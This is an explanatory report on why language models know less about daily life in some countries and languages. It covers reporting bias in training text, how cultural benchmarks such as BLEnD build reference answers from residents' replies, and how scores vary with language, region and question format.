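# Fairness and reliability of language models across cultures and regions: why everyday knowledge matters

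## What everyday knowledge is and why models see little of it

Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to text with text. People ask them about work and study, and also about meals, visits, gifts and holidays, where the right answer often depends on where the person lives.

The right answer to an ordinary question can depend on the customs and circumstances of the people involved, even when the question is not about culture and the person asking has no obvious reason to mention a country. For example, a guest might ask how to reply when a host offers a second helping. In some homes, a polite guest declines once or twice before accepting, and the host keeps offering until then. In others, the host stops after the first "no, thank you", even if the guest declined only to be polite and is still hungry. Someone planning a week of family dinners needs a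 plan that fits what the nearest shops sell, which meal of the day is the big one, and what the household does not eat. Someone choosing a date for a team event might suggest the second week of February 2027, which falls in the Lunar New Year holiday and at the start of Ramadan, the Muslim fasting month. Many European schools also take a winter break that month. Which of these matters depends on the team.

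### What counts as everyday knowledge

Everyday knowledge is what most people in a place know about ordinary life there, such as when families eat dinner or how to decline an offer. Researchers who build benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models) use similar definitions. *Global PIQA* (2025), which more than 350 researchers wrote by hand, covers what most people in a community broadly know. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes questions about such things as the usual snack for preschool children. A "place" can be a village or a region, though most researchers settle for countries.

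Whether the bakery opens on a public holiday is everyday knowledge, unlike an encyclopedic fact such as the capital of Ethiopia, which a foreigner can look up as easily as a resident. The date of the holiday is a borderline case, because the government publishes it and everyone living there knows it anyway.

Everyday knowledge is different from values. Two neighbours can disagree about divorce and still agree on what time dinner guests arrive. The two are harder to separate in the case of gifts. Knowing that hosts in a town expect visitors to bring something is everyday knowledge, while thinking the hosts are right to expect it is a value, and the question "is it rude to come empty-handed?" involves both.

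Knowing a language well also doesn't guarantee everyday knowledge. A model can write faultless Spanish and still suggest dinner at six in Madrid, where people usually eat later. Some cases require both kinds of knowledge. In much of northern England, "tea" can mean the evening meal, so someone reading an invitation to tea needs to know that meaning of the word and when people usually eat the meal.

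*Global PIQA* makes it possible to roughly separate knowledge of a language from local knowledge. One part of the benchmark has 103 questions about how objects behave, with as little local content as possible, and native speakers checked the translations. The other part has 100 questions per language that native speakers wrote themselves, about 60% of which involve local foods, customs or the like. In the May 2026 version, the best score that any model reached in Lingala, a language of the Congo basin, was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. For Plateau Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, the figures were 95% and 76%. Scores dropped even though guessing should have helped more on the local questions, which offered two answers rather than four. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best score on the translated questions was only 33%, when guessing alone gives 25%, so models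 struggle with the language itself. *Global PIQA* acknowledges that the local questions vary in difficulty from language to language, so the size of any one drop is only a rough measure of the gap in local knowledge.

### How a model learns from text

A language model learns facts from text rather than having developers write them in by hand. Developers give the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an algorithm compares those probabilities with the word that follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that after a mistake, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its many small processing units. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine it in post-training, using selected examples and feedback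 on its answers.

Suppose that many sentences in the training text place Spanish dinners at nine or ten in the evening. Each one adjusts the model's weights slightly, making those hours a more likely prediction after a mention of Spain. If hardly any sentences give the dinner hour in a small town in Chad, training does little to make the local hour more likely, and the model will most likely predict whatever hour is common in the rest of the text.

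### Why the text is thin

People seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. Linguists call the resulting skew in text reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", and "green banana" more common than "yellow banana". Writers mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. Similarly, someone describing a family dinner has little reason to add that it took place at the usual time.

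Kamath and colleagues studied this bias in image captions. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, describe where one object is in relation to another. The word "black" appears in 3.2%. Models trained on such captions did badly at position and counting, and more data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not fix this. But when people were given more detailed instructions for describing the same pictures, they mentioned number and position two to three times as often. Extending this finding from captions to everyday knowledge such as mealtimes is an inference, though a natural one. Myung and colleagues also gave missing documentation as a reason for building BLEnD, but they asserted this without searching any training text to check.

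People often explain their customs to outsiders in travel guides, recipe blogs and forums for new arrivals, and models surely benefit from this writing. But places that attract more visitors will get more of it, and it tends to cover what strikes a stranger as unusual.

The supply of text is also very uneven across languages, though estimates vary with the method. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, with Spanish next at 6.0%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which counts pages instead of sites, puts English at about 20% and Chinese at 19%. A large population does not guarantee much text. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but accounts for under 4% of pages in the OBDILCI count. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free archive of web pages feeds many training sets, acknowledges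 an "overrepresentation of English-language content" and in December 2024 invited speakers of other languages to help correct it. Having less text to train on lowers accuracy even on questions with no local content. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model with publicly downloadable weights in *Global PIQA*, averaged 91.0% on the translated questions in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training.

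A language can have plenty of text but little about some of the places where it is spoken. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of text by topic, place and whether they touched on culture. Among the Spanish web pages with cultural content and an identifiable place, 32% concerned Spain, 13% Mexico and 4% Chile. Among the equivalent Portuguese pages, 74% concerned Brazil and 11% Portugal. India came up most often across all languages, so the imbalance is not simply between the West and the rest of the world. The 50 most frequent places in the same web sample included only one in Africa and one in South America.

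Sahu and colleagues also compared the stages of training. They found cultural content in 65% of their pre-training sample, 12% of a set of instructions for post-training, and under 1% of a set that teaches step-by-step reasoning. About 24% of the real user prompts they labelled were cultural, a much larger share than in the later training sets. The 65% figure calls for caution because the label covers any named dish, holiday or translation task, which is much broader than everyday knowledge, and because the sample deliberately took similar amounts of text from most languages, while web text is spread unevenly across them. The team also labelled whole documents from pre-training but only the prompts from later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention something cultural. The decline is probably real, since mathematics and code make up so much of post-training, but these figures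 are a poor measure of its size.

### What researchers have tested

The most direct evidence is for the link between how often something appears in training text and whether a model can recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through pre-training and found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted correct recall, across languages and from early in training. The study covered factual recall in general, not everyday knowledge specifically.

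Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied what a model learns about everyday food and clothing from its training text. They used OLMo-7B, an older model whose training text anyone can search, and had it complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably eats at dinner or is probably wearing. They collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures. Then they searched the training text for documents that linked each dish or garment to that culture, and counted the item as memorized if the link was much stronger than for other cultures. The more documents mentioned a culture, the more of its foods the model had memorized (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the same held for clothes (0.54). For some rarely mentioned cultures, the model had memorized nothing. It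 gave generic answers such as "chicken" or "t-shirt", or items from a better-documented neighbouring culture, such as a kimono for a Korean.

This is about what one would expect if frequency drives everyday knowledge, but it is a correlation in one model. Part of it may come from the measure, because a culture that few documents mention has few chances to pass a test based on counting documents. More mentions do not always help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) reports that models working in Arabic struggled with the Arab names, places and foods that appear most often in the training text. In English, this happened only for places and personal names, in rare cases where the translated word has several meanings. A raw count of such a word can include many sentences about something else. Other properties of the text have not been a better guide. *The Role of Dataset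 Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) found no combination of linguistic features that consistently predicted cultural scores for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese training sets.

Some everyday knowledge is available on the web even though a model has not retained it. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on multiple-choice questions about daily life in ten countries, with and without web search. Search raised its accuracy on the questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. One question asked for the country's most popular sports team and offered "coffee", "lg twins", "persepolis" and "real madrid". Without search, the model picked Real Madrid. The right answer was "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee sports club, which has a presence online. Even with search, the model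 got about a quarter of the Ethiopian questions wrong. Some of these errors may involve knowledge that nobody has written down, and others may be failures of search.

In a stricter test, Sahu and colleagues changed the training data of small models, with about 3 billion weights, to see whether everyday knowledge improved. When they trained one further on only the culturally labelled part of an instruction set, its score on BLEnD fell by 0.8 points and its mathematics score by 5. When they instead trained on the full set with the labels attached, scores rose by 8 points on a benchmark of social acceptability, but the BLEnD score was 1 point lower than without labels. These results do not support the team's hypothesis that sparse data causes cultural failures, but I think they are only weak evidence against it. The multilingual examples were translations of English prompts, and sorting or labelling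 them cannot add facts missing from the set, such as the name of a local dish.

### Academic strength and everyday topics

If frequency in text matters this much, models should do well on subjects that textbooks and encyclopedias repeat and worse on what people pick up from daily life and the media. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested this with TriviaRoomQA, a benchmark of quiz questions that people wrote for other people. Its French set has 8,640 questions on 288 topics, from French cheeses to Alan Turing, at three levels of difficulty. A parallel set has the same 3,300 questions in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the one it gives the highest probability. The study covered 30 downloadable models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and no closed commercial models.

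On the French set, the models averaged 69% in history, 67% in mathematics and 63% in geography, but only 49% in films, 47% in food and 46% in music. Every model gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental township in India, but only four of the 30 correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. Larger models scored higher overall but still did worse on the everyday subjects.

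Surprisingly, European, Asian and American models all scored higher on questions about Africa than on questions about Europe. Mosolova and Seddah attribute this partly to the topics: the African questions cover ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones include Belgian beers and half-forgotten comedians. A high score for a continent can therefore result from encyclopedic questions and be weak evidence of knowledge about daily life there.

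A small comparison with five French speakers suggests that harder questions don't fully explain why models did worse on music than on history. The models beat the people on the six topics where models did best, but lost to them on the six where models did worst. On those six weaker topics, the people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models' scores stayed near 25%, the level expected from guessing, throughout. The sample is small and consists of the researchers' colleagues, but the pattern is consistent with a model that has read almost nothing on a topic, for which easy questions are as hard as difficult ones.

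Scores also do not divide neatly between academic and everyday topics. The score on nature questions was 47%, no better than on food. About 40% of the French questions are about people, films and news rather than customs such as how to answer a host. Mosolova and Seddah warn against reading the scores as a measure of cultural competence, meaning the ability to know local practices, notice when they matter and answer accordingly. TriviaRoomQA is good evidence that skill in school subjects does not carry over to other common knowledge, but only indirect evidence about customs.

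Accuracy also varied with the language of the question. Average accuracy on the parallel set was 51% in English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch. Aya-32B, the most accurate model, scored 69% in French and 61% in Dutch on the same questions. On average, a model answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. Chance explains part of that figure, since a model guessing at random in all six languages would produce such a mixed result about 82% of the time. The gaps in average accuracy are harder to attribute to chance, and they appear even though all six European languages have a good deal of text online.

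## What counts as a correct answer about a culture

No reference book lists what people in a town eat for breakfast, so researchers building a benchmark ask the people who live there. They combine several people's replies into a reference answer and score models against it. How they combine the replies can change a model's score considerably.

### From residents' replies to a score

For BLEnD, Myung and colleagues put each question to five people from the country or region concerned. All had lived there for over half their lives, except in the case of North Korea. Working separately, they each wrote up to three short answers or replied that the question did not apply to their culture. When someone did not know, the team discarded the reply and collected a new one. One or two reviewers from the same place then removed replies that had misread the question and merged different wordings of the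 same answer, such as "go to bed" and "sleep". This left a vote count for each answer.

Merging answers takes judgement. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest built on an expanded version of BLEnD with more than 30 language-place pairs. The contest's reviewers merged "apple" with "apples" but kept "fruit" separate from "mango".

Suppose five people name the usual breakfast in their town. Three write "rice porridge", one writes "flatbread" and one writes "flat bread". After the two spellings are merged, porridge has three votes and flatbread has two. If only the majority answer counts, a model gets the point for "porridge" but not for "flatbread". If every listed answer counts, it gets the point for either. "Toast" is wrong under both rules. If a benchmark has ten such questions and a model gives the majority answer to six, the minority answer to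 three and an unlisted answer to one, it scores 60% under the majority rule and 90% when every listed answer counts.

BLEnD uses both rules. In its short-answer questions, which a model answers in its own words, any listed answer is correct, while in its multiple-choice questions the correct option is the one with the most votes. When British annotators named street foods, kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips got two votes each. All three are correct as short answers, but the votes don't show which is best. Answers can tie even when everyone agrees. For example, all five South Korean annotators named both Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival, and Lunar New Year as holidays when families reunite.

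Five people is also a small sample. Suppose that 60% of the invented town would say flatbread and 40% would say porridge. Five residents picked at random would produce a majority for porridge about 32% of the time. Requiring four of the five to agree cuts that risk to about 9%, but leaves the question without a reference answer 58% of the time. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators sometimes came from the same locality, so real panels may do worse than randomly picked ones.

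Checking a model's words against the list introduces further errors. Ousidhoum and colleagues accept a short answer only if it matches a listed one, after adjusting for differences such as word endings and accents. They decided against matching by meaning because a croissant and a piece of cake are similar in meaning but are different breakfasts. This method marks some right answers wrong. When one team in the contest had people rate its Persian answers, the ratings were 18 percentage points above the automatic score.

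### When agreement counts as knowledge

Anthropologists dealt with this problem decades before language models. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes a method for a researcher who knows neither the right answers to her questions nor how much each informant knows. The method estimates both from the pattern of replies. It assumes that people who know a subject tend to agree with each other, while people who are guessing make different mistakes. The University of Manchester's introduction to the method, *cultural consensus analysis*, compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

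The researcher compares every pair of informants across all the questions, gives more weight to people who agree with the rest, and uses those weights to work out the answers. In the invented town, suppose the two people who said flatbread agree with most others on the rest of the questionnaire and get a weight of 0.9 each, while the three who said porridge rarely agree with anyone and get 0.4 each. If the researcher simply adds up the weights, flatbread wins by 1.8 to 1.2 despite having fewer votes. In *Culture as Consensus*, four informants were sometimes enough for good results on familiar subjects, so a panel of five is more defensible than it sounds. But BLEnD counts every vote equally, so it lacks this correction.

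The method also requires one shared answer. If a town has two communities that eat different breakfasts, people in the smaller one still know what they eat, and it would be a mistake to treat them as poor informants.

A model can agree with the majority without knowing a culture well, as Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) stress in *Carefully Considering Culture*. They applied a version of the consensus method to the World Values Survey in ten countries and had ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B, answer the survey as if they came from each country. On some subjects, the models agreed with the consensus more closely than the human respondents did on average. On corruption, the models' combined answers matched the human consensus on at least 80% of the questions, but the models agreed with each other more than people did. A user who relied on them would get the majority view right but underestimate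 how many people dissent.

That study covers values rather than daily habits, but the same caution applies to everyday knowledge. In BLEnD, 63.2% of annotators on average gave the top answer. A model that always gave the top answer would therefore match it more often than a typical annotator did, without knowing the place any better.

### Countries with more than one answer

Most benchmarks use countries as a stand-in for cultures. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for India. They asked 25 people, five from each of five regions, 611 questions about everyday life, and recorded a reference answer for a region only if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had a reference answer for 132 questions, but the answers were the same across regions for only 52 (39.4%). For example, people in the north, west and centre said shops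 most often offer discounts around the festival of Diwali, while people in the east named another festival, Durga Puja.

The 39.4% figure depends on a strict rule, under which "silk" and "silk and cotton" count as different answers to a question about festive fabrics. When asked how pilgrims travel, people in some regions answered "trains and buses" and people in others answered "public or private transport or on foot", which may be a difference in phrasing more than in practice. A looser rule would result in more agreement. But some differences are clearly real, such as the games people named for the harvest festival, which were kite flying in Central India and jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, in the south.

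When answers differ by region, a model that doesn't know the user's region will end up favouring one of them. Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79 multiple-choice questions on which at least three regions had different answers, without naming a region. An unbiased model would pick each region's answer about 20% of the time. The models picked Central India's 25–29% of the time and North India's 22–26%, and it was mostly the east's and west's answers that they picked less often. A benchmark with a single Indian answer could miss this bias, or even reward it if most of the annotators came from the north.

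The team also asked short-answer questions that named the region, and the results depended heavily on how they scored partly correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fully correct answers 14.1% of the time and partly correct ones 75.3% of the time. It ranked seventh of the eight models when only fully correct answers counted, but third, with a score of 51.7%, when partly correct answers earned half a point. In a sample of 100 of its partly correct answers, the only fault in 89 was extra information. One question asked which colours people in West India avoid, and the reference answer was black on auspicious holidays. Models also mentioned mourning periods and the day of the new moon, which may well be true for some families.

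Even within a region, customs differ by religion. When BLEnD's Indonesian annotators named the holiday on which the whole family gathers, Eid al-Fitr got four votes and Christmas got three. Eid is a sensible answer for a mostly Muslim country, but it is wrong for many Christian households. The majority rule drops Christmas. If every listed answer counts, a model can get full marks without distinguishing between Muslim and Christian households. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse differences by religion, caste, gender, or between city and countryside.

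### What most people do and what the user needs

A reference answer describes what most people in a place do, or at least what a panel thinks they do. Someone asking a model for help may do something different, and may also want something other than what they usually do. The majority practice is useful when the model has no other information about the user. If the panel in the invented town is representative, a model that assumes a user eats porridge will be right for about three people in five. The other two will need to correct the model, which should then drop the assumption.

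A family that has moved from South Korea to Canada might celebrate Chuseok with relatives and Canadian Thanksgiving with friends, so neither country's reference answers describe them well. BLEnD's rule that annotators should have spent over half their lives in a place is a reasonable way to find people who know it, but it also excludes most recent migrants. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) draws on research in which one person can take on several cultural roles. On that view, a separate list of answers for Korean Canadians would help less than asking the family which celebration they are planning.

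Someone who rejects a local custom, such as bringing gifts when visiting, may still need to know about it. If they ask what guests usually bring, the majority answer is the right one. But an accurate list of suitable gifts doesn't help if they ask for a polite message explaining that they will come without a gift. Zhou and colleagues mention that, similarly, some people want a system to understand their dialect but not to write in it.

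Customs also change. Suppose wedding guests in a town used to bring household goods but recently switched to sending money by phone. A benchmark from before the switch would mark the current answer wrong, and a model that learned from older text might score well because its knowledge is out of date. During the change, older and younger residents might each give an answer that is right for their own friends. Madhusudan and colleagues describe their answers as a snapshot from 2025, so later users can at least see how old the answers are.

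Some stereotypes are also common practices. In 2024, Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4 often answered food questions about West Java with "seblak", a spicy dish that comes from there. The dish is popular, and one Indonesian annotator listed it as a street food, so it counts as a correct answer to the street food question. The problem is how often GPT-4 repeated it across other food questions, which someone can see only by reading the answers together. Leaving stereotypes out of a benchmark can also leave out everyday knowledge. BLEnD's organisers told question writers to avoid questions such as who usually does the housework, although most residents know the answer.

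### The objection that culture is not trivia

Zhou and colleagues argue that these difficulties come from treating culture as a collection of facts. They draw instead on sociocultural linguistics, which studies language as part of social life. In this account, people create culture as they deal with each other. One of their examples is a confrontation between two Latina students from rival gangs at an American high school. One challenges the other in Spanish, and the other tells her not to speak it because her Spanish isn't good enough. The first student uses Spanish to show that she is Mexican, the second disputes her right to do so, and both reinforce the link between Spanish and Mexican identity. A question about which language Mexican American teenagers speak would miss what the students are doing with Spanish.

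They also looked at the limitations stated in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Of these papers, 36% used nationality to separate cultures, 28% acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group, and 12% acknowledged that their data could not keep up with change.

Their strongest claim is that datasets of facts about groups, when extracted from online discussions, can only teach stereotypes. Many people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", but a post about how Midwesterners say "pop" shows what its writer finds notable about Midwesterners. The argument is weaker against BLEnD, whose makers asked residents directly, but it still has some force. A British person who answers a question about what British people like to eat is giving an opinion about other people rather than reporting what they eat themselves.

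Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the goal of general cultural competence with a more modest one, localization, which means adapting one application to a stated group of users. A recipe app, for example, might suggest ingredients that suit the user's cuisine. For a health chatbot, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality.

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers for looking for culture only in tasks they have labelled cultural. In Korea, an email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather, which benchmarks based on English rarely take into account. A literal translation of "Good question!" may be grammatical in Korean and still sound awkward. Culture also affects scoring. The paper cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily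 gave high scores. Differences between countries in ratings of a model's helpfulness may therefore come partly from how people use the scale.

They call on researchers to examine the cultural assumptions in every test, including the choice of task, the scoring and the style of conversation, and to design tests with the people who will use the models. But they agree that knowing cultural facts is important. One of them, Alice Oh, also worked on BLEnD and its 2026 extension, so the critics and the benchmark makers overlap.

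In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 benchmarks and made several of the same criticisms. They object to letting a few annotators represent a whole group and to taking a majority vote as the truth, and they want benchmarks to record disagreements instead of removing them. They would still keep the nation as a category, alongside local communities and ties that cross borders.

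Ousidhoum and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that culture is broader than what they measure, citing both Zhou and colleagues and AlKhamissi and colleagues. They stay within national borders and a fixed list of topics because this makes it practical to recruit annotators and cover many places, and they encourage others to add regions and more annotators. This is a reasonable defence of building the benchmark, but it doesn't make the reference answers fit people whom a national category describes badly. Someone who sees only a table of scores also won't see the warning that the benchmark measures only part of culture.

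Low scores are informative even if the objection is right and knowing such facts is only a small part of dealing well with people. All five British annotators said that families reunite at Christmas, and all five Algerians said that schools teach French as well as English. A model that misses many answers like these lacks knowledge that most residents have, unless the fault is in the matching. A high score is weaker evidence of competence, since a model can know every common breakfast in a town and still ignore what a particular person asks for.

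Comparing models on the same questions also remains useful, because their answers are scored against the same panel's answers under the same rules. Comparisons between countries need more caution. When every listed answer counts, a model has more ways to be right if the panel named six different dishes than if it agreed on one.

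## How much models know about daily life in different countries

Models answer questions about daily life in some countries much better than in others. The size of the measured difference depends on the language of the questions, whether they are multiple choice, and how strictly a program checks the answers.

### BLEnD in 2024

Myung and colleagues built BLEnD from 500 question templates: 105 on food, 92 on holidays and leisure, 88 on sport, 84 on education, 68 on working life and 63 on family. They filled in the names of 16 countries or regions, from the United States and China to Northern Nigeria and Assam in India. Native speakers translated the questions into the local languages, so the benchmark covers 13 languages. The team tested 16 models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each model answered every short-answer question twice, once asked directly and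 once told to answer as a person from that place, and the team averaged the two scores.

When tested in the local languages, the 16 models averaged 79.22% on the US, 69.08% on Spain, 50.78% on Iran, 41.92% on North Korea, 21.18% on Northern Nigeria and 12.18% on Ethiopia. GPT-4, the best model overall, scored 83.2% on the US but 25.9% on Ethiopia. These models are now several generations old, so the figures do not describe the chatbots people use today.

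Models did worse on food and holidays than on work and education. People who reviewed samples of GPT-4's wrong answers judged 48% of those for Ethiopia to be stereotypes. Most stereotyped answers were to questions about food or festivals, where GPT-4 offered something traditional that did not fit the question. When asked about Azerbaijan, it invented a famous basketball player, gave answers that fitted other countries in the Caucasus, and sometimes replied in Turkish. It often described South Korea when asked about North Korea.

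A model can sometimes answer a question about one country correctly by giving another country's answer. The annotators' answers overlapped most between Indonesia and West Java, the US and the UK, and Spain and Mexico, so a model trained on a lot of text about American habits will get some British questions right even if it has learned little about Britain. Northern Nigeria's answers had very little in common with those from Greece, Ethiopia or South Korea, so a model that relies on other countries' habits will be right less often there.

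### How much of the gap is language

The 79% and 12% figures are for different languages as well as different countries. The American questions were in English and the Ethiopian ones were in Amharic, which has far less text online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the 12% figure without naming the language, so a reader could easily take it as a measure of how little models knew about Ethiopia.

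Myung and colleagues asked about Ethiopia in English as well as Amharic, and the scores were much higher in English. GPT-4 went from 25.9% in Amharic to 46.0% in English, and GPT-3.5 from 3.7% to 40.0%. HyperCLOVA X, a model from the Korean company NAVER, went from 1.5% to 45.3%, so it evidently contained a fair amount of information about Ethiopian life but could barely use it in Amharic.

Fourteen of the models (all but Qwen1.5-14B and Aya-101) averaged 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic, 41% on Ethiopia in English and 81% on the US. Switching from Amharic to English narrowed the gap with the US from 69 points to about 40. The remaining gap is still large, but the Amharic score suggests that the models knew much less about Ethiopia than the English score does.

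A model's score on local knowledge also depends on the language of the questions. GPT-4 scored 45.9% on questions about Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 37.7% in English, and Claude 3 Opus scored 77.9% on questions about Iran in Persian and 61.3% in English. A model may have learned about a local custom from text in the local language and recall it more easily in that language. Its English answers also have to match translations of what the annotators wrote, and the name of a dish or a game can be hard to translate. Averaged over all the models, scores were higher in the local language for Spanish and Chinese, but higher in English for Azerbaijani, Sundanese and Amharic. Myung and colleagues infer that models do better in the local language once they are good enough at it. If so, the higher of the two scores is the better guide to what a model knows about a place.

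The reference answers account for some of the remaining gap. American annotators gave an average of 4.4 different answers per question and Ethiopian annotators 2.6, so more answers about the US counted as correct. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-4 scored 69.7% in English on South Korea, which had only 2.8 answers per question, but 54.1% on Assam, which had the most (4.7). The panels also differed in size, with 87 people recruited online for the US and the same five people answering every question for Ethiopia. All five were men, and four had a master's degree, so their answers about family life or cooking may not be typical.

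GPT-4's scores can differ widely between countries that share a language. In Korean, it scored 81.0% on questions about South Korea and 49.3% on questions about North Korea. Poor Korean cannot explain this 32-point gap, although differences in vocabulary may have contributed. Reviewers found that 18% of the North Korean answers they checked used words found only in the South. North Korea is an extreme case because so little writing about ordinary life leaves the country. Three of its five annotators had spent less than half their lives there, and some of their answers may be out of date. In Spanish, by contrast, GPT-4 scored 79.0% on Spain and 77.5% on Mexico.

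### The 2026 extension

For SemEval-2026 Task 7, Ousidhoum and colleagues expanded BLEnD from 16 pairs of language and place to 33. The additions include Egypt, Morocco, Japan, Ireland, the Basque Country, Sri Lanka and Singapore. For most of them, they translated BLEnD's English questions into the new language. For some, such as Australia and Ecuador, they kept the language and changed the country name in the questions. At least five local people then answered each set without using search engines or language models.

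The most useful results for judging a model by itself come from the baseline, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The team told it to answer concisely and gave it no examples. It averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, with scores ranging from 31.2% on Morocco in Arabic to 85.2% on Singapore in English. A second baseline, a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 52.0%.

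The average counts Singapore four times, once for each of its official languages. GPT-4.1 did well in all four, scoring 85.2% in English, 80.8% in Mandarin, 76.6% in Malay and 65.2% in Tamil. Without Singapore, its average drops to 56.9%. The 20-point spread between the Singaporean scores may reflect differences between communities as well as GPT-4.1's weaker Tamil. The team recruited people separately for each new language and place, and speakers of Tamil and Malay in Singapore do not all eat the same food or celebrate the same holidays.

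For 13 of the places, GPT-4.1 answered short-answer questions in both the local language and English. The table below covers nine of those places and includes the model's scores on multiple-choice questions, which were in English.

| Place | Short answer, local language | Short answer, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6% | 67.4% | 97.4% |
| Japan | 66.4% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
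| Egypt | 64.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% |
| Sweden | 61.6% | 59.0% | 92.4% |
| Bulgaria | 60.2% | 57.0% | 99.2% |
| Ecuador | 53.2% | 61.2% | 99.2% |
| Basque Country | 46.0% | 53.6% | 93.2% |
| Ireland | 41.0% | 60.0% | 91.1% |
| Morocco | 31.2% | 43.4% | 84.9% |

GPT-4.1 did better in the local language in eight of the 13 places and in English in the other five. The largest difference was in Ireland, where it scored 19 points lower in Irish than in English. The low score is a problem for people who want to use Irish, but it is weak evidence of how much GPT-4.1 knows about life in Ireland. Ecuador is harder to explain, because GPT-4.1 scored 8 points lower in Spanish than in English even though plenty of Spanish text exists. The contest's top system reached 69.8% on the same Spanish questions, so it was possible to match the reference answers.

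Among the new places, GPT-4.1 scored lowest on Morocco in both Arabic and English. Annotators wrote in their native language, and everyday Moroccan Arabic differs considerably from the standard Arabic of the questions, so the model may have lost points by using another word for the same thing. That would not explain its score of 43.4% in English. Most of the spread in its scores remained when all the questions were in English, with a range of 42 points from Morocco to Singapore, compared with 54 points across all the languages.

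### Why multiple-choice scores are so much higher

GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on the multiple-choice questions about the new places, 33 points above its short-answer average of 59.5%. Lucky guesses explain only part of this gap. If the model answered 59.5% of the questions correctly and picked at random from four options on the rest, it would score about 70%.

The options in a multiple-choice question make the right answer much easier to find. Each wrong option is usually an answer that people in another country gave to the same question. Suppose a question asks what Bulgarian schoolchildren eat as a snack, and three of the four options are typical of Korea, Mexico and Ethiopia. A model that associates those foods with those countries can rule them out and pick the fourth, even if it couldn't have named a Bulgarian snack. Even when it can't rule out all three, recognizing a familiar answer is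 easier than producing one.

The multiple-choice set also leaves out many awkward questions. When Myung and colleagues made the original version, they dropped any question that did not apply in one of the countries or on which no two local annotators agreed. For the new places, Ousidhoum and colleagues had local reviewers flag questions with more than one correct option. Models also answer with just a letter, so they cannot lose points for spelling or phrasing.

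BLEnD combines the same correct answer with different sets of wrong ones, so one template can produce many multiple-choice questions. As a result, the mix of topics varies between countries. In the original set, 58% of the multiple-choice questions about Iran concern holidays, compared with 18% of the short-answer questions. Only 20 of West Java's 2,345 multiple-choice questions are about family. A country's score can therefore depend heavily on a few templates.

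In 2024, countries came in almost the same order on short-answer and multiple-choice questions, with a correlation of 0.98 between the models' average scores in English. But multiple choice makes the gaps between countries look smaller. On the original BLEnD questions in English, GPT-4.1 scored 38 points higher on the US than on Ethiopia in short answers (80.2% against 42.2%), but 18 points higher in multiple choice (95.2% against 77.2%). On the 2026 additions, the order also changed with the format. GPT-4.1 did better on Australia than on Bulgaria in short answers (72.0% against 57.0%) but worse in multiple choice (90.3% against 99.2%).

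Short-answer questions are closer to how people use chatbots than multiple-choice questions are. For example, a parent might ask what to pack for a child's first day at a new school in Sofia, without listing possible answers. Multiple-choice results are more relevant when the user has already narrowed the options, for example to wine or flowers as a gift.

### Leaked questions and strict matching

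Myung and colleagues published BLEnD in 2024, so later models may have been trained on its questions and answers. Some results in the 2026 contest are hard to explain otherwise. One system that used GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the original Chinese questions and 97.8% on the Ethiopian ones, but averaged 59.5% on questions about the new places. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers trained GPT-5 and Gemini on BLEnD, so they base their main results on the new data.

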